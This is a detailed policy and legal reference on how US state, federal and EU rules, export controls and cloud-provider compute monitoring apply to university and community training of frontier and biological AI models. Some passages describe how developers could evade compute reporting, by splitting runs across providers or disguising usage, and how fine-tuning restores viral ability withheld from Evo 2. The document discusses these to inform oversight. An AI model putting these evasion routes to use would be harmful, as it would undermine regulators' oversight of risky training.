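The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model but doesn't define the word. Unlike New York's law, it doesn't mention nongovernmental organisations or groups acting in concert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that SB 53 has no academic exemption and notes that it may apply to developers outside California because nothing in it limits its scope to the state. Columbia could therefore be exempt in New York but have duties in California for the same model.

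Public universities have a plausible argument that SB 53 doesn't apply to them. In a case about a public hospital system, a California appeal court referred to a general rule of interpretation that exempts government agencies from liability under the state's Labor Code. The court also had to consider whether the rule protected only sovereign powers. In 2024, the state's Supreme Court ruled for the hospital system.

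In *Wells v. One2One Learning Found* (2006), as summarised by FindLaw, California's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but that charter schools and their operators were, even though charter schools count as part of the public school system. By analogy, the University of California might not be a "person" under SB 53, while a separate non-profit that it set up to train models would be. The analogy is imperfect because the court was interpreting a different statute, and SB 53 requires judges to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

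Stanford cannot make that argument because it is a private university. If it trained a frontier model, it would also have to follow SB 53's whistleblower rules, which cover every frontier developer. It could not stop staff who manage serious safety risks from telling the state's attorney general about a substantial danger, and it would have to inform those staff of their rights. A judge could award attorney's fees to an employee who won a case over a violation of these rules.

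SB 53's definition of deployment helps researchers because it excludes giving a third party access to a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A university could therefore send an unfinished checkpoint to another laboratory for testing without first publishing a transparency report. New York's law and the federal bill make the same exception, but the exception ends once the university posts the weights for general use.

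### The federal bill has no exemptions

The version of the FRONTIER Act that the US House of Representatives received in July 2026 covers any "entity" that trains a frontier model, with no exemption for universities or open-source projects. It would also override New York's law, so universities there would lose their state exemption and have federal duties if they train a frontier model.

Under the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a substantially modified frontier model, and releasing a model weight is one of the bill's examples of a substantial modification. A university that first offered a frontier model through a website and posted the weights six months later would therefore probably need a second report, even if it hadn't changed any parameters.

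Releasing a model's weights may count as a substantial change under the bill, but only if the release requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't specify when a release would require one. It instructs the Commerce Department to set criteria within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

### Export controls and published technology

Unlike the AI laws, US export controls generally don't cover published information. Under the Export Administration Regulations, most technology and software is "published" once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Model weights posted for anyone to download and share fit that description, but a release that requires approval for each user or forbids redistribution may not.

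A second exclusion covers unpublished results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily shared widely. It applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A team can therefore usually discuss such results with a foreign student without a licence.

In January 2025 the US government issued controls on model weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A large open release could therefore have freed weaker closed models from control. Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would be rescinded.

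The publication exclusion covers only information, so a university still needs to check the rules before it ships GPUs abroad or works with an organisation under sanctions. Separate restrictions on helping foreign weapons programmes can also apply to Americans whose work involves only public information.

### A university model paid for by a company

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If a company pays a university to train a model and then releases it as a company product, the company is the provider and has the provider's duties. If the university publishes the model under its own name, the university is the provider, regardless of who funded the work.

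The same rule applies when a company uses a public supercomputer. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The standard formula gives 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which is above the threshold for general-purpose models. Because Tilde developed and released the model, it is the provider, rather than LUMI's owners.

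For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the state laws could make both the university and the company that commissioned the run responsible. They cover a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training", and the company might fit the second description. In New York, the company couldn't rely on the university's exemption. The university might also have trouble relying on it if the contract looked more like product development than academic research.

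When a company funds research, the terms of the contract can matter more than the amount of money. If the company can block publication, the team may lose the export exclusion for fundamental research. If the company has decisive influence over the research organisation and gets preferential access to its results, the organisation cannot use the EU's copyright exception for research.

### A research model behind a paid service

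Suppose a university trains a model for a research project, publishes a paper and later sells access to the model online. In the EU, the university becomes the model's provider no later than when the service opens, and the exclusion for research before release no longer applies. The sale also makes it very hard to argue that the model's sole purpose is scientific research. The university needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If paying is the only way to use the model, it also needs full documentation.

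It is less certain whether the open-source exemption applies if a university sells a hosted version of a model but also gives the weights away. A recital to the AI Act treats paid technical support and other paid services related to the software as monetisation, which would end the exemption. But if anyone can download and use the full model without buying anything, the model itself probably still counts as free, even with an optional hosted version on sale. A model would not qualify if companies had to pay for a licence while academics could use the weights for free.

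If a university sold access to a model, the sale would probably fall outside New York's academic exemption. In California, it would count as deploying the model, which requires a transparency report if the university trained the model with more than 10^26 operations.

A cloud company that charges to run the university's open-weight model doesn't become its provider merely by hosting it. If another company builds a chatbot on the model, that company is responsible for the chatbot as an AI system, and the university remains the model's provider.

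### A spin-out that takes the weights

University researchers often form a company to sell what they have developed. In the EU, who counts as the model's provider depends largely on whether the university licenses the weights to the company or transfers the whole project. If it licenses the weights, the university will usually be the model's provider, and the company will be the provider of the products built on the model.

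A university can be the provider even if it never dealt with anyone in Europe. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a developer that supplies its model to a company outside the EU, which puts it into a system and sells that system in the EU. The developer is generally the provider, unless it clearly excluded such use. An American university that wants to leave European duties to its spin-out should therefore say so in the licence. If the university instead transfers all rights before any release, and the spin-out publishes the model under its own name, the spin-out is more likely to be the provider.

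American law leaves a larger gap. The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act made the recipient responsible when a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The 2026 version has no such clause and covers only whoever trained the model. If a university trains a frontier model and transfers it to a spin-out, the university can claim the academic exemption. The spin-out isn't covered because it didn't train the model, and light fine-tuning wouldn't make it a frontier developer. The model could then be sold in New York without anyone having duties under the Act.

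California and New York add the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including any organisation that controls it, to the developer's own. A spin-out that trains its own frontier model could therefore be a large frontier developer from its first day, even with no sales, if a wealthy university controls it.

Under the federal bill, the university would remain the frontier developer after the transfer. An emergency order to suspend the model would also bind the university's successors and assigns, so it would still apply to the spin-out that owns the weights. But the bill's ban on new state duties protects anyone who "owns" an AI model, so states could not close the gap in reporting duties.

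### A consortium across countries

Many academic models appear under a project's name. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of how open various models are, credits Apertus to the Swiss AI Initiative and EuroLLM to UTTER, an EU-funded research project. Neither the Swiss AI Initiative nor UTTER is a university or company that could sign a contract.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, although in some cases the consortium itself can be. For Apertus, the provider is therefore probably one or more of the institutions leading the Swiss AI Initiative, and a written agreement naming one of them would remove most of the doubt. Under the open-source exemption, the Swiss partners do not have to appoint an EU representative while the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold. A member university in France or Germany would not become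 a separate provider just by contributing data or staff.

A consortium that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations could count as a single "person" under New York law, because the definition includes groups acting in concert. Any academic exemption would cover only the New York members, so a joint project between Columbia and Stanford could leave Stanford with all the duties.

It's also unclear how the revenue test applies to a group of universities that develop a model together. Affiliation requires control, so working together doesn't make universities affiliates, and each one's revenue would normally count separately. But if New York treated the whole group as the developer, it might add the members' revenues together, which could make a group of small universities a large frontier developer.

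### Volunteers with no legal entity

BigScience was a research collaboration of more than a thousand people. The company Hugging Face helped to organise it, but BigScience itself never became a company or an association. In 2022 it published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Training it on about 366 billion tokens took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP on France's Jean Zay supercomputer.

A group like this can still have a provider under the AI Act, whose definition covers people, legal entities, public authorities and any "other body". Hugging Face, as a coordinator, would be the most obvious candidate for BLOOM. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. The provider is harder to identify in a looser group with no coordinator. It might be the person who posts the weights, but a hobbyist could reasonably claim to have no duties,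 based on the recital on non-professional and scientific work. A website that only stores the files is not the provider.

The developer can be easy to identify even when a model is trained on pooled computers. Machines on three continents helped to train INTELLECT-1, but Prime Intellect organised the run and published the result, so the company, rather than the people who lent GPUs, would be the developer under any of these laws.

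New York's definition is the clearest for a volunteer group that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, because it counts a group acting in concert as a person. In California it is uncertain whether the developer would be the group or its individual members, and the federal bill doesn't define "entity". The state penalties for failing to file reports apply only to large developers, so a group with no revenue would risk little. The federal bill's penalties apply to every frontier developer, and if there were no organisation to fine, a regulator might have to pursue individual volunteers. EleutherAI started without a legal form and became a non-profit in 2023.

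## What cloud providers know and report about training runs

Even when a model's developer can't be identified, whoever supplied the GPUs has a record of how long they ran. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers should therefore act as a checkpoint between developers and the state. Banks already play a similar role by verifying customers and reporting suspicious payments, as do airlines by checking passengers' identities and refusing to board some of them. Developers would keep their own legal duties, and regulators could check developers' reports against the providers' records.

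The proposal targets the few companies that train the most powerful models. Most university projects are far below that scale, but the methods work the same way for any customer.

### Four jobs for a provider

In this scheme, the provider secures its machines, keeps records, verifies what customers are doing, and cuts them off if necessary. Providers already do much of this for business reasons.

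Cloud providers secure the buildings, hardware and network, while customers manage their own passwords and encryption. Heim and colleagues think a careful customer of a careful provider is safe from most opportunistic thieves but not from state-backed hackers. For a fully open model, this security matters mainly before release, because the weights are public afterwards.

Record keeping means storing who rented which machines and when. Verification also requires the provider to compare those records with what the customer says it did. For example, if a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large model that it would have had to report, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that account and tell the regulator if it doesn't.

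A cloud provider can easily enforce rules at the account level because it can close an account at any time. Blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

All this assumes the provider is independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues worry about AI companies that own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company, since both sides then gain from a false report. They suggest inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases. The Swiss supercomputing centre's records on Apertus wouldn't be a fully independent check, because its engineers took part in the project.

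### What a provider can see

The table summarises what commercial providers can learn about a customer's work. It is based on the analysis by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six such providers.

| Information | What it reveals | Already collected? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who holds the account | Yes | Often, with false details |
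| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The largest run that was possible | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Which chips work together, and roughly how hard | Yes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of the operations performed | By some providers | Same |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is learning | No | The provider doesn't normally see it |

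A large pretraining run is recognisable because many chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular bursts and send little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, using records of more than 3,000 GPU jobs from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The software told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, and other researchers have had similar success using only data on power use.

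Heim and colleagues doubt that these results would hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even 95% accuracy may be too low if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government, since a provider that checked 1,000 jobs would misclassify about 50. An operator looking at one job at a time could also miss the size of an academic training run. Apertus, for example, ran as a chain of separate jobs with crashes and restarts.

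Cloud providers cannot see the training data, so usage records alone would not have shown a provider that Evo 2 was being trained on DNA rather than text. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models, so whether a run was reportable could depend on its training data.

Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one fact about a training run, for example that it did not use a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Some chips, including the H100, support this with a protected area whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. In 2024 the methods for doing this with AI training were still at the research stage. A fully open project can publish its data, but publication alone doesn't prove that nothing else went into the model.

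### A university rents 512 GPUs for 30 days

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn it into a procedure for auditing cloud companies. A company would collect its usage and billing records, then calculate for each job

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

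The calculation rearranges the hardware formula from the start of this reference. The cloud provider would add up each customer's jobs, compare the total with the hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or an approved auditor. If it had not measured utilisation, it could assume a standard value or estimate it from power use.

Suppose a university rents 512 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. At 30% utilisation the formula gives

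(9.9 × 10^14) × 0.3 × 2,592,000 × 512 = 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The bill would be for 368,640 GPU hours, or about €737,000 at €2 an hour. That is enough compute to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens.

Even if every chip ran at full speed for the whole month, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the provider can tell from billing records alone that nobody could have trained a systemic-risk model from scratch in this one rental. The provider can't tell from those records whether the run passed 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's level for general-purpose models, because that depends on utilisation. At 30% utilisation, the run would have passed that level by a wide margin. At the 5% implied by Lucie 7B's recorded hours, the total would be only 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

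The formula also gives one total for all the computing the customer did. The university might have trained one model with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or ten models with 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP each, all below 10^23. It might also have trained nothing and used the GPUs to run a finished model for its students.

Cloud providers also have a gap in their knowledge when a customer starts from somebody else's weights. If the university used all 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to modify Apertus 8B, it would exceed the Commission's one-third limit and become the provider of a new model. The same work on Apertus 70B would be far below the limit. The cloud company's records would be nearly useless for telling the two cases apart because they don't include the name of the model the customer uploaded.

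Reporting rules also need a standard definition of peak speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here, the same calculation gives about 38,000. If each company could choose its own figure, the reported totals would not be comparable.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checking whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business, and give unusually high compute use by a biological research lab as a possible warning sign. This check would work badly for universities, which have experts in almost every field and whose biologists now train large models as part of ordinary research. Avellar and Grunewald consider the check weak on its own, and note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

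### Runs spread over several providers

A developer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run between providers, but Heim and colleagues expect this to be difficult at the frontier. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last, so a threshold just above today's models would force a developer to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid attention at all of them. They recommend that providers check the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute it uses, because a customer who switches providers halfway through a run will already have been using chips at a suspicious rate.

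Academic and community projects split their work for innocent reasons. NAIRR applicants may divide their experiments between two machines because that is what the programme can offer. None of the scattered hosts that trained INTELLECT-1 could have measured more than its own part of the run.

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposes that cloud providers use private set intersection, which lets two companies identify the large customers they share without revealing the rest of their customer lists. The check would apply only to customers close to the threshold, so it would leave out a university with 512 GPUs.

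### What happened to the American rules

The United States came close to giving providers duties of this kind. The table shows the three main steps.

| Step | Who would report | What they would report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Owners of clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s with networking above 100 Gbit/s | Existence, location and total computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
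| Proposed rule, January 2024 | US cloud companies | Large training runs by foreign customers, after checking who those customers were | Still a proposal when the order was revoked |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of clusters of at least 10^20 FLOP/s with 300 Gbit/s networking | Activity each quarter and plans for the next six months | Same |

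The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Biden's order added the reports on AI training. The proposal would have required cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer, including those renting a single small server, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Mondaq reports that the companies would have had a year after the final rule to set up the checks.

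Under the proposal, a training report would have contained the customer's name, address, means of payment, email and internet addresses, and telephone number. The proposal covered large models that could help in cyberattacks, but it left the Commerce Secretary to decide which models qualified.

The September proposal relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) covers "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" with a large enough cluster, so a university would not have been exempt for not being a company. Anyone who had filed a report and then dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep confirming for another seven quarters that nothing had changed. The thresholds in the table come from Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting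 Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

BIS collected some information before the order ended. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing the most powerful models.

When Biden's order was revoked, its instruction to collect reports on training runs and clusters ended too. The identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order, but a law-journal article from autumn 2025 still described the January 2024 text as a draft rule.

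Under a narrower restriction that remains in a BIS policy statement, Americans may need a licence to help train a model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo. A provider that knows nothing about the model's purpose has little basis for applying this restriction.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that export rules did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026, so a foreign customer could often rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress (H.R. 2683 in the House and S. 3519 in the Senate), would let BIS regulate such access where it threatens national security or foreign policy. This could bring back customer checks for some foreign users, although BIS would still have to write the rules. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee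 passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. This would help find smuggled chips but wouldn't reveal what anyone trained on them.

Neither bill would revive the register of large clusters. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't either, because its reporting duties fall on developers.

### Alps and the old cluster line

Alps can perform about 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about a tenth of the 10^20 threshold in Biden's order. Its speed in 8-bit arithmetic is roughly double that, still only about a fifth of the threshold. The order wouldn't have applied to Alps anyway, because it is in Switzerland. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100-class chips. JUPITER has less than a quarter of that number, and Vista in Texas has 0.6%.

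No public research machine described so far would therefore have had to register, but a machine below the registration threshold could still be large enough to train a frontier model. At 30% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would need 39 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a slower one would take longer. The threshold was based on a machine's speed and did not account for how long one project might use it. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that it would have missed some clusters capable of training frontier models, but thought it would still help the government find the main owners.

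The gap matters less for public centres, since machines such as Alps and JUPITER are publicly known and their owners publish the number of chips. Outsiders lack a record of how much of each machine went to each training run, but the cluster reports wouldn't have included that.

### When a university centre is itself a provider

The January 2024 proposal applied to any "U.S. person" offering infrastructure as a service, which it described as renting out servers that customers can run their own software on. A university that sells spare GPU hours to local companies fits that description. A national centre that grants free allocations probably does too, because the 2021 order's definition includes complimentary services. A cluster reserved for a university's own staff and students fits least well, because they are members of the institution rather than customers.

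The proposal could also have made universities resellers. It counted American resellers as providers, so an American programme that bought commercial cloud time and passed it on to other institutions might have had to run identity checks. A European university that let a partner institution use part of its account with an American cloud company might have counted as a foreign reseller, and the cloud company would then have had to make sure the university checked its users.

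Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to organisations that use their machines only internally, so that a company can't avoid them by saying it has no customers. But they would exempt anyone without the capacity for frontier work, so the operator of a departmental cluster would have no duties, whoever used it.

For foreign students, location would have mattered more than nationality, because the 2021 order treats anyone located in the United States as a US person. An Indian doctoral student working in Austin would not have been a foreign customer, but a collaborator logging in from Delhi would have been. A visiting researcher who went home and kept the account would have become a foreign customer, even if the work stayed the same. Checking passports on the first day would not have been enough, so a computing centre would have had to keep track of where its users were.

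The extra work might have been modest for programmes such as ACCESS, which already vet people before granting an allocation. It would have been a bigger change for a small centre that gives an account to anyone a professor vouches for. Providers could have applied for an exemption by showing that they followed good security practices, but preparing the application would also have taken work.

Heim and Egan propose identity checks only above a high compute threshold, initially 10^26 operations, which would spare most researchers. Below it, cloud companies would tell the government every six months how much computing power they had supplied to each region, without naming customers. A university with 512 GPUs would be part of a regional total. This seems to fit the risk Heim and Egan have in mind better than checking every foreigner who rents a server, but it would miss small biological models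 and the removal of safeguards from existing models.

### Privacy and free-speech objections

In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) examines whether the US Constitution would allow such reporting. Her answer depends mainly on whether the government wants usage figures or the customer's data.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but a company can become the government's agent if the law makes it search. Google has to report images of child abuse when it knows of them, but no law makes it look for them, so a federal appeals court held that its voluntary scanning was not a government search. Lu thinks the January 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because it required reports only on what providers knew. A law that made providers inspect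 training data might fail it.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have none in the telephone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. By analogy, the number of GPUs and the hours rented are probably unprotected. Lu argues that encrypted training data is different, since encrypting a file is like locking a box.

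The legal scholar Orin Kerr disputes the comparison because he sees encryption as closer to writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from translating a letter they already hold. The reply is that a good encryption key can't be guessed, whereas anyone can learn a language. More recent Supreme Court decisions also favour privacy for digital records, including a 2018 ruling on location data held by phone companies. No court has settled the question for data stored in the cloud.

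It is also unclear whether customers give up their Fourth Amendment rights by accepting a provider's terms of service, since courts have reached different conclusions. This matters at TACC, whose terms state that users have no expectation of privacy from authorised staff. Because TACC belongs to a public university, there is little question that it acts for the government, and the Fourth Amendment applies to its own searches.

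Providers have a separate claim under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts, such as GPU hours, if the burden is reasonable. A court might be much stricter about a rule that required providers to give their opinion on whether a customer's model could assist a cyberattack.

Lu also argues that the government could not make a cloud company write software to break its own encryption, because courts have treated some computer code as speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts reached a final decision. Critics reply that code that only performs a function isn't speech. Lu answers that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy. This is the least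 convincing part of her case, since almost any feature a company advertises could qualify by the same reasoning. She is more convincing when she objects on practical grounds that a general back door would expose every customer in order to find a few, and that those few could add their own encryption.

Supporters of provider reporting have mostly accepted these limits. Heim and colleagues reject direct access to customers' code and data, and suggest that providers report only when they have good reason to suspect a violation. Heim and Egan go further, saying that controls based on billing data involve no privacy trade-off. This claim is more plausible for a large company than for a university, where one account may belong to a single doctoral student and a jump in GPU hours can reveal an unpublished project.

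European researchers have another problem when they rent from American companies, because identity reports would send their personal details to the US government. The EU's highest court has already struck down two agreements on transferring data across the Atlantic. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

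Limiting reports to usage figures avoids most of the constitutional problems, but Lu concedes that it also makes the reports less useful, because the figures that are easiest to collect are poor indicators of how dangerous a model is.

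## Does a small training budget justify light oversight?

GPU hours and FLOP are poor indicators of danger, yet most of the rules described so far leave smaller training runs alone. The case for doing so has five premises:

- A model's abilities depend mainly on how much compute went into its training.
- Only a highly capable model could help someone cause severe harm.
- Universities and volunteer communities will keep training on a small scale.
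- Heavier duties would cost research more than they would save.
- Openness and the institutions' own review will catch most of the remaining problems.

The case is weakest where it relies on openness to replace other checks, and where the model is a biological one.

### What training compute predicts

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article that defends thresholds, presents the evidence that models' abilities increase with compute. When developers increase compute, parameters and data together, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. All the university models compared earlier used more compute than that.

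Academic models also still use much less training compute than the largest commercial ones. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, 15 times the compute used to train Apertus 70B.

The case for light oversight needs a stronger claim about thresholds than their defenders make. The law-journal article treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", so a large training run gives a regulator a reason to test the model, and the test results then matter more than the FLOP count. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to be ready to change both the metric and its cutoff.

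A filter of this kind can justify looking closely at large models, but it doesn't show that small ones are safe. The article says that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks, and that a lower threshold was therefore unwarranted at the time. That judgement rests on the models' record up to then, when no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

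Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but researchers disagree widely about how fast. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets a low figure by holding data and model size fixed, so that only the algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a higher figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that also covers better data and post-training.

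The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. The estimate is based on the models that reached an existing level of ability with the least compute.

The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for an ability that now needs 10^26 FLOP to come within the training budget of Apertus 70B.

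| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to come within 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Almost 6 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 18 months to 4 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (likely range 2 to 50) | 14 months (8 months to 4 years) |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 8 to 12 months |

None of these rates deserves much confidence. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the estimates rest on few models, and some such calculations give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. In a simpler comparison, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad multiple-choice test, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement each year.

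A university that never raises its budget can still train a more capable model every year, because training is becoming more efficient. Even at the slowest rate of improvement, a national research centre could match an ability that only the richest companies can afford now in about six years, without a bigger computer. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) concludes that a FLOP limit meant to prevent dangerous models has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

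Some evidence suggests that small developers benefit least from algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from changes that help only in large training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

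However, the "small" experiments here used at most 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute for Apertus 70B. Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer's advantage over the older design was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. That is a long extrapolation, but if it holds, the larger university models already get most of the benefit. The finding is reassuring about a student with one GPU but is weak evidence about a project on the scale of Apertus.

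### Borrowed ability and compute spent in use

A small training run can also draw on a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed about 3% of the teacher's training compute. K2 Horizon's developers similarly used other companies' models to write much of its training text. Counting only the compute used to train the new model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

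*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that current methods of improving a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, add as much ability as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. For Apertus 70B, that would mean performing like a model trained with 3.4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The real gain would be smaller because the Apertus team already did some of this work in post-training.

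In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) objects that thresholds ignore the compute people spend when they use a model. A model that reasons at length, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can do better with no extra training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that requires 10^26 training FLOP from a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 from one that makes many attempts.

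One reply is that heavy use also takes a lot of computing. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with very heavy use, such use may be feasible only on large clusters, which are easier to monitor. This reply works best when the developer or a cloud company runs the model. A university that has published its model's weights has no record of who runs them or how much compute those people use.

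Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, and the test results for university models fit that view. K2 Horizon's flagship roughly equals GPT-5.6 Terra at using software tools but has well under half of Terra's score in research-level physics. A regulator can learn something about both models from their training compute, but not whether to expect similar scores or a large gap on a given test.

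### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that moderately capable models add little danger. In a Massachusetts laboratory, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks for five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

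Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models in the trial were probably stronger than anything a university had trained by then, so a model like Apertus would presumably have helped a novice even less.

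The result is weaker than it looks because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

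The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the steps into one process. But the participants were all beginners, who may not notice when a model's advice is wrong. A trained biologist might get more out of the same model. Developers have also released much stronger models since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

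The trial therefore supports the narrow claim that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn many beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It provides no evidence about models that work directly with genetic sequences.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

Evo 2, the open DNA model, took about a third as much compute to train as Apertus 70B, but still far exceeded the revoked US order's reporting threshold for biological models.

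The order set a lower compute threshold for biology because a specialised model can be hazardous without being large or generally capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers set it to seek them instead, as a test, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours. The article also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed minimal compute compared with frontier language models.

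Evo 2's developers tried to make the model less dangerous by leaving viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on how to govern such models. As intended, the model was worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks. This also made it less useful to scientists who study those viruses for good reasons.

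Because Evo 2's weights are public, other people can train it on the data its developers left out. James Black and colleagues tried this in late 2025 by fine-tuning the model on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It recovered part of the missing ability, although on one of their tests it did only slightly better than chance. Withholding data makes misuse take more effort and skill, but it doesn't permanently remove an ability from an open model. None of these tests shows that Evo 2 could help someone make a working pathogen.

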